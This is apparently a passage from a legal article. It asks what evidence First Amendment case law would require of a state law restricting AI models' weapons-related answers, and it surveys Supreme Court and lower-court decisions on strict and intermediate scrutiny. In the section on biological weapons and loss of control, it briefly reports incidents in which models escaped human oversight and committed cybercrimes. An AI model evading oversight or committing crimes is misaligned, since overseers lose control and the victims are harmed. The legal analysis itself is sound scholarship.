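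The challengers cited academic studies which found that large contributions do not change politicians' positions. Other studies found that they do, and Souter thought the conflict left little reason to doubt the state. Conflicting research hurt the government's case in *Brown*, because mixed studies fall short of the proof that strict scrutiny requires. Under an easier test, a judge who already finds a harm plausible can keep that belief when the studies are mixed. Souter also said that Missouri might have needed more evidence if the challengers had cast real doubt on its case, and a large AI developer could afford to try to raise such doubt.

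The Court has since become less willing to accept this kind of proof, even in campaign finance cases. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), it struck down limits it had upheld in 2001 on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Most states largely let parties coordinate such spending freely, and no evidence of resulting corruption had appeared. The majority called that absence "a strong sign" that the concern was too speculative to support a federal limit. Scalia had made much the same argument in his dissent about Florida's judges.

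### When common sense has been enough

| | *Burson* | *Williams-Yulee* | *Went For It* | *Shrink Missouri* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of scrutiny | Strict | Strict | Intermediate | "Closely drawn", easier than strict |
| Regulatory tradition | About a century | Since the 1970s | New rule | Similar federal limits upheld in 1976 |
| Agreement among states | All 50 | 30 of the 39 that elect judges | Not part of the argument | Many states had limits |
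| Evidence of harm | Historical accounts of bribery and intimidation | Intuition | Surveys and complaints | Affidavit, press reports, scandals, a referendum |
| What speakers could still do | Campaign more than 100 feet away | Campaign freely and raise money through a committee | Advertise in other ways, or write after 30 days | Donate up to the limit and volunteer |

A long tradition helped Tennessee a great deal, but *Williams-Yulee* suggests that a state can win without one. (The Court also relied on tradition in *Paxton*, though under intermediate scrutiny.) Both strict scrutiny cases involved wide agreement among the states, which shows that many legislatures saw the same problem, although they may have copied each other.

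Courts may excuse a lack of data when a harm is hard to measure, but that difficulty is not itself evidence of the harm. Otherwise the government would have won *Alvarez*, since public respect for a medal is about as hard to measure as public confidence in a judge. The restriction was small in all four cases, which probably explains more of the results than any other factor in the table.

Both strict scrutiny cases also concerned institutions that the government runs, and Blackmun stressed that Tennessee was protecting one constitutional right, the right to vote, from the exercise of another. An AI law against weapons instructions would not protect a constitutional right in this way. A private person who releases a nerve agent commits mass murder but does not violate the Constitution, which mainly restrains governments. A developer would quote Blackmun's footnote and argue that his relaxed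 standard of proof does not apply beyond the polling place.

### Professional consensus in *Chiles v. Salazar*

In its most recent case involving expert agreement, the Court ruled against the state. Colorado had barred licensed therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with clients, challenged the law. In March 2026 the Court ruled 8–1 that the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny to the ban on Chiles's talk therapy. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy"*, explains that the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that test but strongly hinted that the law would fail it.

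Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, wrote that Colorado and 25 other states had acted on the medical profession's "broad consensus" that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. In her view, Colorado's law regulated medical treatment and restricted speech only incidentally, so strict scrutiny should not apply. The majority considered the consensus itself a possible danger and worried that such laws could stop medical knowledge from developing. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "the people lose" when government turns "prevailing opinion into enforced conformity", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling*.

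Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that a medical consensus about harm to children was not enough to justify a preemptive restriction. That overstates the formal holding, since the Court did not finally decide whether Colorado's ban could pass strict scrutiny. But the Court did not apply a more lenient test because of professional agreement, and Gorsuch's reasoning gives lower courts little encouragement to treat such agreement as proof. The decision leaves some older rules in place. According to the health law center CHLPI (2026), the Court distinguished Colorado's ban from common medical regulations such as licensing and malpractice law.

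The majority's main objection was that Colorado let therapists express one view of a client's sexuality or gender and not the other. An AI law banning instructions for making a nerve agent would avoid that objection, because it would apply whatever the writer thinks of nerve agents. Howe reports that Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". Gorsuch's worry about the growth of knowledge also has less force here, because a working recipe for a nerve agent is not a minority opinion that science may one day vindicate. His worry would matter much more if a state kept models from discussing broad areas of virology because most experts currently thought them too dangerous.

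### Applying the conditions to weapons information

The government's best historical argument is that American law has restricted some technical information about weapons for decades. Mark and Scher see the classification of sensitive nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for controlling dangerous AI research. They note that physicists began withholding results voluntarily before the government required it. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

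That story supports the common-sense idea that keeping technical knowledge from the wrong people can slow a weapons program. It is weaker evidence that secrecy laws have prevented attacks. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the success of nuclear secrecy may be indirect, and that building a bomb also required infrastructure. Stevens could have made the same objection here as in *Burson*, since nuclear secrecy has always been in place alongside the difficulty of building a bomb.

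A tradition of government control does not make every control constitutional. Export rules for military technology once covered encryption software, and an academic named Bernstein sued to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. A federal trial court agreed that the rules' licensing requirement was a prior restraint on speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to presume that a scheme for classifying AI research is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

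How much proof the government needs would depend largely on how a judge described its claim. "Detailed instructions for chemical weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands" is an old and highly plausible claim, so under Souter's approach in *Shrink Missouri* it should need little proof. "AI models substantially increase the number of people who could carry out a chemical attack" is a new claim, and experts disagree about it. Surveys can measure that disagreement, but averaging the answers does not remove it. The second description fits most AI laws better, because the government has to justify a law aimed at models by what models add to the information people can already find.

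A state that banned dangerous answers would be nearly alone, since none of the three state laws on frontier models bans categories of output. Under the reasoning of the 2026 campaign finance decision, a developer could also point to the absence of catastrophes in all the states without such a ban. The state could reasonably answer that corruption should be common enough to show up somewhere if the law permits it, whereas a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in several decades.

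The state would have more trouble explaining its lack of data than Tennessee or Florida did. Blackmun excused Tennessee partly because nobody could remember elections without the law, but people have been using capable models without an output ban for years. Roberts excused Florida because public confidence is hard to define. Deaths from a chemical attack are easy to define and count, and so far the count for AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks is zero. Researchers can also test whether a model gives accurate answers and whether it helps people complete related tasks. A judge who knows such experiments are possible will probably want to see the results.

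The size of the restriction is the condition that a legislature can most easily control. A ban on step-by-step instructions for a short list of weapons would leave people free to discuss chemistry, military history and weapons policy, much as Tennessee's voters could campaign anywhere outside the zone. Once a court accepts that some restriction is necessary, *Burson* and *Williams-Yulee* also give the state some room in drawing the boundary, because under both opinions a law must be narrowly tailored but need not be "perfectly tailored". That room would help a state include the margin of safety that Salib thinks regulators need, but if the margin covered rat poison, the state would probably need evidence about rat poison too.

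## Legislative predictions in Turner, Holder and Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

A legislature that can't support its law with a long tradition or much data may ask a court to accept its prediction instead. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted such predictions in cases about cable television, terrorism and online pornography. In each case it had a particular reason to trust the government more than it did in *Playboy* or *Brown*. A state defending an AI law would struggle to invoke most of those reasons.

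### Cable companies and broadcasters in *Turner*

In 1992 Congress ordered cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and the larger systems had to reserve up to a third of their channels for them. Congress was worried about the households without cable, about 40% of the total. It predicted that cable operators, which competed with local stations for advertising, would drop many of those stations, and that free television would deteriorate as the stations lost viewers and revenue. Cable companies sued because the law took away some of their control over what they showed.

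In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law requiring cable systems to carry local stations was content-neutral, since it protected those stations whatever they broadcast. Intermediate scrutiny therefore applied. In a part of his opinion joined by three other justices, Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will alleviate them in a direct and material way. But he added that legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence, and that courts should defer to their forecasts as long as Congress has drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

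The government had not met even that standard. It had no evidence that stations had gone bankrupt, given up their licenses, cut back their broadcasts or lost serious revenue because cable systems had dropped them. No one knew how much cable programming the law would displace, either. The Court sent the case back for more evidence.

The parties spent the next 18 months collecting evidence. The record grew to tens of thousands of pages and combined material from three years of congressional hearings with new expert reports, sworn statements and documents from the cable industry. In a 1988 government survey, 280 of the 912 stations that responded said cable systems had dropped or refused to carry them. Broadcasters described bankruptcies, reduced operations and lost revenue. The record now also included evidence that the burden on cable companies was fairly light, since 94.5% of cable systems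 had not had to drop any programming.

The Court upheld the law 5–4 in 1997. Kennedy asked whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, which is a much easier test to meet than whether Congress was right. The cable companies also had good evidence, since the number of broadcast stations and their advertising revenue had kept growing without the law, though more slowly. That evidence might have defeated the law under the rule in *Playboy* that the speaker wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, but under *Turner* it only showed that Congress had to choose between competing predictions.

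*Turner* helps a cautious legislature in two ways. Kennedy considered evidence gathered after the law passed as well as what Congress had seen, so a government that legislated on a thin record could commission better studies for the trial. He also wrote that Congress need not "wait until the entire harm occurs" before acting, which is about as clear a rejection of the occurrence reading as the Court has given. But the word "entire" matters, because cable systems had already dropped stations and Congress was predicting more of the same. A forecast of an AI catastrophe has to infer, from what models can do, a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out with their help.

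Scalia's refusal in *Brown* to extend this deference to a content-based law makes sense. If Congress was wrong about broadcasters, cable companies needlessly lost a few channels, but no subject disappeared from television. A law based on a mistaken forecast about violent games would have kept a particular kind of story from minors. Deference would also have let California choose which psychologists to believe, and a legislature that dislikes some kind of speech can usually find a study linking it to harm.

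### Expert help for terrorist groups in *Holder*

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group that the State Department has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. Support includes money, weapons, training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations for relief. The PKK was fighting an insurgency in Turkey in which, by the U.S. government's account, more than 22,000 people had died. The organization and several other plaintiffs sued because they feared prosecution.

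The Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Roberts, writing for the majority, agreed that the law restricted their speech because of its content, since they could share general knowledge with the PKK but not specialized knowledge or a specific skill. He therefore rejected intermediate scrutiny and applied a more demanding test, which he did not call strict scrutiny.

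The government mainly argued that support is fungible, because a group that receives free training can spend the money it saves on attacks. It said that terrorist groups do not keep their peaceful and violent work separate. It also argued that outside help makes a group look legitimate, which makes it easier to recruit members and raise money, and that such help angers allies like Turkey. Roberts added that the PKK might use these lessons to open peace talks and gain time to recover from a setback, or to win relief money from the United Nations and spend it on violence.

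In *Holder*, the government relied mostly on a congressional finding that any contribution to foreign terrorist groups helps their crimes, and on a State Department official's affidavit. California would have lost *Brown* with similar evidence. Chief Justice Roberts considered it enough in *Holder* because the law was preventive and concerned national security, where information is hard to obtain and threats change. He wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle", and he deferred to the informed judgment of Congress and the executive branch.

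Breyer, who had voted to uphold the law in *Playboy* and would later do the same in *Brown*, dissented in *Holder*, joined by Ginsburg and Sotomayor. He accepted that terrorists could easily convert money, food or computer training to other uses, but did not see how they could convert lessons in petitioning the United Nations, and the government had offered no data on this. He also thought the argument that such help makes a group look legitimate had no natural stopping point, because independent praise, which the law allowed, might do the same. He would have let the government punish this kind of speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism.

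Breyer was right about the evidence, because a group saves nothing on free lessons in peaceful negotiation if it would never have paid for them. *Holder* is valuable to governments because the government won with a weak causal argument, but how valuable depends on how far the decision reaches.

Roberts tried to keep the ruling narrow. The plaintiffs could still say whatever they liked about the PKK, including that it was right, provided they spoke independently. The law covered only speech to foreign groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist organizations, or speech made under their direction or in coordination with them. Roberts said the Court was not suggesting that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech shown to benefit terrorists, or that Congress could apply the same ban to support for domestic organizations.

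In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court again deferred to the government's national security judgment, this time about the risk that China would collect Americans' data through the app, but it applied only intermediate scrutiny.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

Mark and Scher think a court could see the AI-assisted spread of biological weapons as similar to the danger in *Holder*. They worry that the court might find loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, too abstract. Their proposal to classify AI research may depend on convincing the court otherwise.

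The government would have a better causal argument about biological weapons than it had in *Holder*. Accurate instructions for enhancing a pathogen would be useful in the attack itself, whereas in *Holder* the government had to argue that lessons in diplomacy free up money for bombs. Officials might also know about particular plots or groups from intelligence they could not publish, and Roberts was sympathetic to that difficulty.

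The comparison is much weaker on who receives the help. In *Holder*, the government knew which groups would get the training and what they had done. A chatbot's users are mostly students, scientists and curious people, and the developer usually does not know which of them are dangerous. A law against knowingly giving a designated terrorist group access to a model would fit *Holder* almost exactly, and the existing material support law probably covers much of that already. A ban on giving certain answers to anyone looks more like a restriction on independent speech, which Roberts left for another case. The government could fairly reply that a chatbot's answer to one user is closer to private training than to a pamphlet, but the developer would still usually not know whether that user is dangerous.

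How much a court defers to a prediction also depends on who makes it. In *Holder*, Roberts deferred to Congress and the executive because they are responsible for national security and foreign affairs. New York and California are not, so they could not claim the same deference for their frontier AI laws, however good their experts were. The federal government would have a stronger claim for a law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, particularly if the officials who tested the models explained their conclusions to the court. Even then, it would have trouble relying on *Holder* if the predicted attacker were an American working alone.

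Mark and Scher are probably right that loss of control would be harder to defend, but only partly because the risk is abstract. There is also no designated enemy whose intentions intelligence agencies can assess, and many of the people who know most about the danger work outside the government. The risk has become less abstract since Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. A year later, ARI and its allies cited incidents in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. These incidents would give the government some evidence, but it would still be asking the court to infer a catastrophe from much smaller events, without the foreign enemy that made the justices willing to accept such an inference in Holder in 2010.

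### Age checks in *Paxton*

The US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires visitors to a commercial website to prove they are at least 18 if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. They can use government identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a minor gains access. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

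In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the Texas law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. The appeals court asked only whether the law had a rational basis, the easiest constitutional test to pass, and let Texas enforce it. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3.

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, began with *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which allowed states to keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them but that adults have a right to see. He reasoned that the power to keep minors out must include the ordinary means of doing so, such as the age checks used for alcohol, tobacco and fireworks. He concluded that adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid proving their age first. On this view, the law directly regulates only the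 unprotected activity of viewing the material without proof of age, and its burden on adults is incidental. Thomas compared it to a ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court upheld in 1968 against a protester who had burned one.

Texas needed very little evidence in Paxton. The law's sponsors had said that pornography was addictive, affected brain development and led to risky sexual behavior, and Thomas reported these concerns without examining any research behind them. He did cite figures on exposure, noting that 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone in 2024 and that Pornhub had added 1.36 million hours of new content in 2019. But nobody in the case disputed that sexually explicit material could harm children, whereas an AI developer would dispute a state's claims about catastrophe.

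Thomas acknowledged how much the choice of test mattered. In *Ginsberg*, the Court had upheld New York's law even though it thought it "very doubtful" that the state's finding of harm expressed an accepted scientific fact. Thomas wrote that the Court could not have set that doubt aside so easily under strict scrutiny, and cited *Brown* as a contrast. Intermediate scrutiny also answered the objections that had defeated earlier laws. Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method, even if filters might work as well as age checks or better, or deal with the whole problem at once, even though minors could still find pornography through search engines and social media.

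Thomas wrote for the majority that strict scrutiny works only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances", which means a government that has to meet it will rarely succeed. He counted one free speech case, *Holder*, in which the Court had held that a law triggered and satisfied the test, and he called it unusual because the Court had deferred to the executive. His count leaves out *Williams-Yulee* and *Burson*, in which strict scrutiny had the support of only four justices.

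Those are the cases a state would most like to cite as examples of laws that survived strict scrutiny on history and common sense. They remain good law, and a judge could say that Thomas's remarks were unnecessary to a case about intermediate scrutiny. But six justices joined them. If an AI law faces strict scrutiny, the lawyers defending it now have to explain why its circumstances are extraordinary. The need to prevent a pandemic is a good argument that the government's interest is important enough, but it does not show that a pandemic is likely or that the law would help prevent one.

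Justice Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Jackson, thought strict scrutiny plainly applied because the Texas law singled out speech by its content and made it harder for adults to see. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to four similar laws, including the one in *Playboy*. Kagan considered showing identification online more than a trivial burden, because a website might sell the information or lose it to hackers. Websites also had to pay at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks. The majority distinguished the earlier cases as bans, but Kagan answered that the law in *Playboy* had only restricted the hours of adult programming, and that the Court had said then that burdens and bans get the same scrutiny.

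Kagan's dissent has the better reading of *Playboy*. She also described strict scrutiny as easier to pass than the majority did, calling it "highly rigorous but not fatal", and thought Texas might well pass if filters and other alternatives turned out to be less effective than age checks. A state defending an AI law under strict scrutiny would therefore do better with her version of the test than with the majority's.

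### Beyond minors and sexual material

A state could easily argue that *Paxton* calls for intermediate scrutiny of a law requiring age checks on chatbots that produce pornography. The argument is difficult to make for an AI law that burdens speech adults and children are both entitled to read. Thomas's argument works only for speech that the government may already keep from some of its audience, and he agreed with Kagan in a footnote that the difference between a ban and a lesser burden does not affect the level of scrutiny when speech is fully protected.

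A state might try to put weapons instructions in that category. *Paxton* mentions speech integral to criminal conduct among the traditional kinds of unprotected speech, and nobody has a right to obtain a nerve agent recipe in order to commit murder. If a law let a model answer the most dangerous questions in chemistry and virology only after users proved that they worked at a recognized laboratory, the state could argue that the law was meant to keep out murderers and only incidentally burdened legitimate scientists by requiring them to show their credentials.

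This argument is better than it may sound, but it has two serious problems. First, a job at a laboratory is much weaker evidence of someone's intentions than a driver's license is of their age. Second, the law would shut out everyone without the right job, and nearly all of them would be adults with innocent reasons for asking. Thomas's reasoning about minors does not cover these adults, because it rested on minors having no right to see the material.

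Shops have checked ages for decades, but there is also no similar tradition of checking credentials before people read technical information. Libraries, for example, do not ask chemistry readers for proof of employment. The Court refused in *Brown* to extend *Ginsberg* from sex to violence, although the audience in both cases was children. Extending *Paxton* to dangerous technical information for adults would be a bigger step. A law that banned the answers for everyone, including scientists, could not use the argument from *Paxton* at all.

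### Ohio's social media law

State laws on children's use of social media have provided the nearest thing to a test of these ideas since 2025. States have plenty of data about children's mental health, but they and the platforms disagree about what it proves. The platforms have challenged the laws almost everywhere.

An Ohio law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account. In April 2025 a trial judge struck it down in a suit brought by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Pinterest. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one on 18 June 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. The record was unusually thin for a case about disputed science, because both sides had agreed to do without expert testimony and the usual exchange of evidence.

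Judge Alice Batchelder described Ohio's studies in the most detail. Many came from a 2023 advisory by the U.S. Surgeon General.

| Study | Result | Limits as evidence for Ohio's law |
|---|---|---|
| 6,595 Americans aged 12–15, followed over time | More than three hours a day on social media went with double the risk of poor mental health | Adjusted for earlier mental health, but participants chose their own hours |
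| 10,904 14-year-olds | Heavier use predicted poor sleep, poor body image and more symptoms of depression, especially in girls | Correlation only |
| Randomized trial | Four weeks without a platform improved well-being by 25–40% as much as psychological treatment | Participants were young adults and older adults |
| Facebook's gradual spread across U.S. colleges (359,827 observations) | Depression rose 9% and anxiety 12% above their earlier levels | Participants were of college age |

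The studies that best separated cause from correlation examined people too old to be covered by the law. Another paper in the record reported that reviews of the research had found small or negligible links and that experiments had given mixed results. This evidence is considerably better than what California had in *Brown*, because depression is a more serious harm than a louder noise in a laboratory, but it still leaves a good deal of doubt about children under 16.

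Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that Ohio had satisfied it. He conceded that much of the evidence showed only correlation, but he thought it stronger than California's because researchers had identified a "potentially significant connection" with serious harms. He said that the Ohio law addressed the effects of using social media and did not restrict which ideas children could see. He added that NetChoice had offered no evidence like that in *Brown* showing that other media had the same effects.

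Clay's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Brown*. A "potentially significant" connection is well short of the certitude Scalia wanted, and Ohio, not NetChoice, had the burden of proof. Clay found Ohio's evidence sufficient because the link between social media and children's well-being was "neither novel nor implausible". That phrase comes from the sliding scale in *Shrink Missouri*, a campaign finance case in which Souter applied an easier test. Clay also cited *Turner*, an intermediate scrutiny case, for the point that doubts about the evidence would at most call for a trial. He called his test strict scrutiny but took much of its standard of proof from these two cases.

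An AI developer would have reason to worry if other judges adopted Clay's reasoning about the evidence. The claim that detailed instructions help people make weapons is neither novel nor implausible, and a state could find a government report describing a potentially significant connection between AI models and that danger. But no other judge on the panel joined that reasoning. Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny applied and did not decide whether the law satisfied the First Amendment. She voted for Ohio because NetChoice had challenged the whole law without showing how it would apply across all the websites and activities it covered. So the ruling lets Ohio enforce its law but does not establish that correlational evidence can satisfy strict scrutiny.

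Batchelder raised a point that AI regulators could use. The Surgeon General had reported that researchers could not measure the harms properly because technology companies withheld data. AI developers also control much of the information about how people use and misuse their models. A court might be more forgiving of gaps in a state's evidence if the company challenging the law had helped create them, but presuming that the missing data would show harm would go too far.

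Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed that social media "can and does harm minors", quoting a 2025 ruling by an Arkansas trial judge, but he was not persuaded that Ohio's law was necessary to address that harm. He would have struck it down even if Ohio's evidence was better than California's had been. A parent had to consent only once, after which a child could scroll all night, and Ritz could not see how that would prevent addiction or depression. The law also restricted access to websites that lacked the features Ohio considered harmful.

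Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice, which had won a similar case the same month. *Netchoice stories*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Gellis on the blog Techdirt, includes a complaint that the court had cherry-picked alarming evidence and that the reasoning in *Paxton* was spreading beyond pornography. The criticism of the evidence has some merit, at least against Clay's opinion. The claim about *Paxton* is less convincing, because Clay cited that decision only for the wording of the tests. He then held that Ohio's law survived the test that *Paxton* had called nearly always fatal, without discussing the tension.

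### California, Texas and other states

California avoided most of the argument about evidence in defending SB 976, which stops platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past activity or personal data unless a parent consents. On 5 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block those provisions for Meta, TikTok and YouTube (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Judge Edward Davila rejected the companies' claim that the feeds were their own expression, writing that a feed that predicts what will keep someone watching is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He did so without having to decide whether the legislature's findings about heavy use, poor sleep, depression and self-harm, which he mentioned as background, proved that feeds cause harm.

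That part of the ruling relied on *Moody*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision about curated speech, not on *Paxton*. It would help an AI law only if a court said something similar about a chatbot's answers, in which case the law might not have to meet strict scrutiny. The comparison is imperfect, since a chatbot writes new sentences instead of arranging other people's posts as a feed does. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objected that the ruling also makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to suspend the provisions during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm.

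Texas did worse when it named the content it wanted to suppress. In late July 2026, a federal appeals court kept a block on rules that would have made platforms shield minors from material that "promotes", "glorifies" or "facilitates" eating disorders, self-harm, substance abuse or grooming, but it upheld limits on targeted advertising, according to MediaPost's *Court Blocks Texas Curbs On 'Harmful Content,' Upholds Ad-Targeting Restrictions* (2026). Calvert's *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (2026) welcomed the block on the monitoring and filtering duties but criticized a dissent by Judge James Ho. A law that listed topics a chatbot must not help with would resemble the blocked content rules more than the advertising limits.

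Not every judge has relaxed First Amendment review since *Paxton*, nor has every justice who joined it. Later in the summer of 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a social media law while a challenge continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had been in the *Paxton* majority, agreed with that order but wrote that the law would likely violate the First Amendment. In February 2026, a trial judge in Virginia wrote that the test under strict scrutiny is whether less restrictive alternatives exist, not whether the law would be effective. Under that approach, a state with excellent evidence of a danger, and even evidence that its law would reduce that danger, could still lose if a developer identified a workable, less restrictive alternative.

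## Harms that depend on someone else's crime

After a developer releases a capable AI model, someone else must ask it for help, decide to use that help, obtain materials and carry out a successful attack before the harm occurs. A state defending an AI law must therefore prove a causal link between speech and harm that runs through another person's crime. The Supreme Court is usually skeptical of such links, though it has accepted a few.

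### Virtual images and real abuse

The U.S. Supreme Court discussed the problem most fully in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), a case about child pornography made without children. In 1982 the Court had let states ban sexual images of real children because circulating the images harmed the children again and selling them gave people a reason to commit the abuse. States could ban even images that were not obscene, the legal term for sexual material offensive and worthless enough to lose constitutional protection. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The adult-entertainment industry's trade association sued, and the Court struck down the extension.

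Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that images of real abuse are closely linked to the crime they record, while virtual images record no crime and have no victim. The government argued that virtual images could still lead to abuse, but Kennedy called that causal link "contingent and indirect" because the harm depended on an unquantified potential for later crimes. He rejected all four of the government's justifications.

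| Government's justification | Answer in *Ashcroft* |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use the images to seduce children | The government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it may reach children |
| The images whet abusers' appetites | A tendency to encourage crime is not enough, and the government had shown only a remote connection |
| A ban would shrink the market for images of real children | Implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution if virtual images sold equally well |
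| Prosecutors struggle to prove that an image shows a real child | The government cannot suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

Kennedy's answer about appetites was partly a complaint about evidence. He wrote that the government would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection", which implies that better proof might have helped. His answer about prosecutors rested on principle, and better data would not obviously change it. That principle is a problem for the margin of safety that Salib thinks AI regulators need, because a state that bans harmless chemistry answers on the ground that nobody can reliably separate them from dangerous ones is also suppressing lawful speech to get at unlawful speech.

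Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the result, was more open to that kind of argument. He thought that if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real images, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful ones. But he would not let Congress restrict speech to solve a problem that had not yet occurred, and in 2002 the government could not name any defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that the images were computer-generated.

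A state could fairly distinguish *Ashcroft* on how the speech was supposed to cause harm. The government feared that virtual images would make people want to abuse children, and courts are especially wary of laws that try to control what people think. Instructions for enhancing a pathogen can cause harm by helping someone who has already decided to kill. This removes one uncertain step from the causal chain, though not the later ones.

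### Silencing one person to deter another

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union and left the tape in a local activist's mailbox. The activist gave it to a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law barred people from disclosing a conversation they had reason to know was illegally recorded. The government argued that the rule would discourage eavesdropping by leaving eavesdroppers with nowhere to publish.

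The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the host and the activist. Justice Stevens wrote that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and that it would be "quite remarkable" to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter someone else. He also found no empirical evidence that the ban on disclosure reduced illegal recording. The government lost even though the law was content-neutral and therefore easier to defend than a content-based one.

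*Bartnicki* is less protective than the lines an AI developer would quote from Stevens suggest. Breyer and O'Connor, two of the six justices in the majority, wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow. The tape included an apparent threat to blow off people's front porches, and the public had an unusually strong interest in hearing it. Stevens also acknowledged that a law may occasionally suppress one person's speech to deter another's crime, and gave the 1982 child pornography decision as an example.

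The order of events differs too. The eavesdropper had committed the crime before the radio host said anything, so the broadcast could at most encourage future eavesdroppers. A model's answer would come before the attack and might supply part of the means. The state could also argue that it needs another method because punishment is a poor deterrent for someone who expects to die in the attack, but that would not prove that restricting the model would work.

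### Incitement and instructions

The best-known rule about speech that leads to crime comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. A government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if three things are true:

- the speaker intends to produce lawless action (intent)
- the action would be imminent (imminence)
- the speech is likely to produce it (likelihood)

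Almost no chatbot answer would meet this test. A developer does not intend an attack, and a biological attack would take weeks or months to prepare, so it would not be imminent. Kennedy drew on this line of cases in *Ashcroft* when he wrote that the government may not ban speech because it raises the chance of a crime at "some indefinite future time".

But *Brandenburg* was about advocacy, and courts have treated detailed instructions differently. In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Perry had followed much of the advice in *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for the publisher, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), allowing the case to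 proceed to trial. Paladin's insurers then settled.

To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin had agreed not to dispute that it had intended to help murderers and had helped Perry. Few publishers would concede this. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could have inferred the intent anyway from the book and its marketing. But it accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes require proof of purpose, so that a publisher is not liable merely for foreseeing that some reader will misuse a book.

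Congress used a similar approach in 1999, when it criminalized teaching people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, and distributing such information. The law, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, applies if the speaker intends the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. It does not cover ordinary chemistry teaching. Violators face up to 20 years in prison.

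A prosecutor using section 842(p) does not have to show that anyone built a bomb or that bomb-making lessons increase bombings. Proof of what the speaker intended or knew replaces most evidence about causation. That proof may also take the speech outside strict scrutiny, as speech integral to criminal conduct. A state that cannot prove such intent or knowledge has to meet *Brown*'s harder requirement and prove that the speech causes the harm.

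### Knowledge and intent

The law professor Eugene Volokh doubted that intent could separate punishable speech from protected speech. His *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) considers all speech that makes it easier to commit a crime or get away with one, whatever the speaker wants. The category includes chemistry textbooks, newspaper stories that identify a witness and explanations of how a security system fails. Most such speech also helps people with lawful aims. Two people could publish identical instructions, one hoping to educate and the other hoping for violence, and the instructions would be equally useful to a criminal. Juries would also have to guess at motives, which would put authors with unpopular politics at the most risk.

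Volokh would instead protect crime-facilitating speech, with three exceptions. The first is speech to a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals. The second is the few kinds of speech with almost no lawful value. The third is information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has valuable lawful uses.

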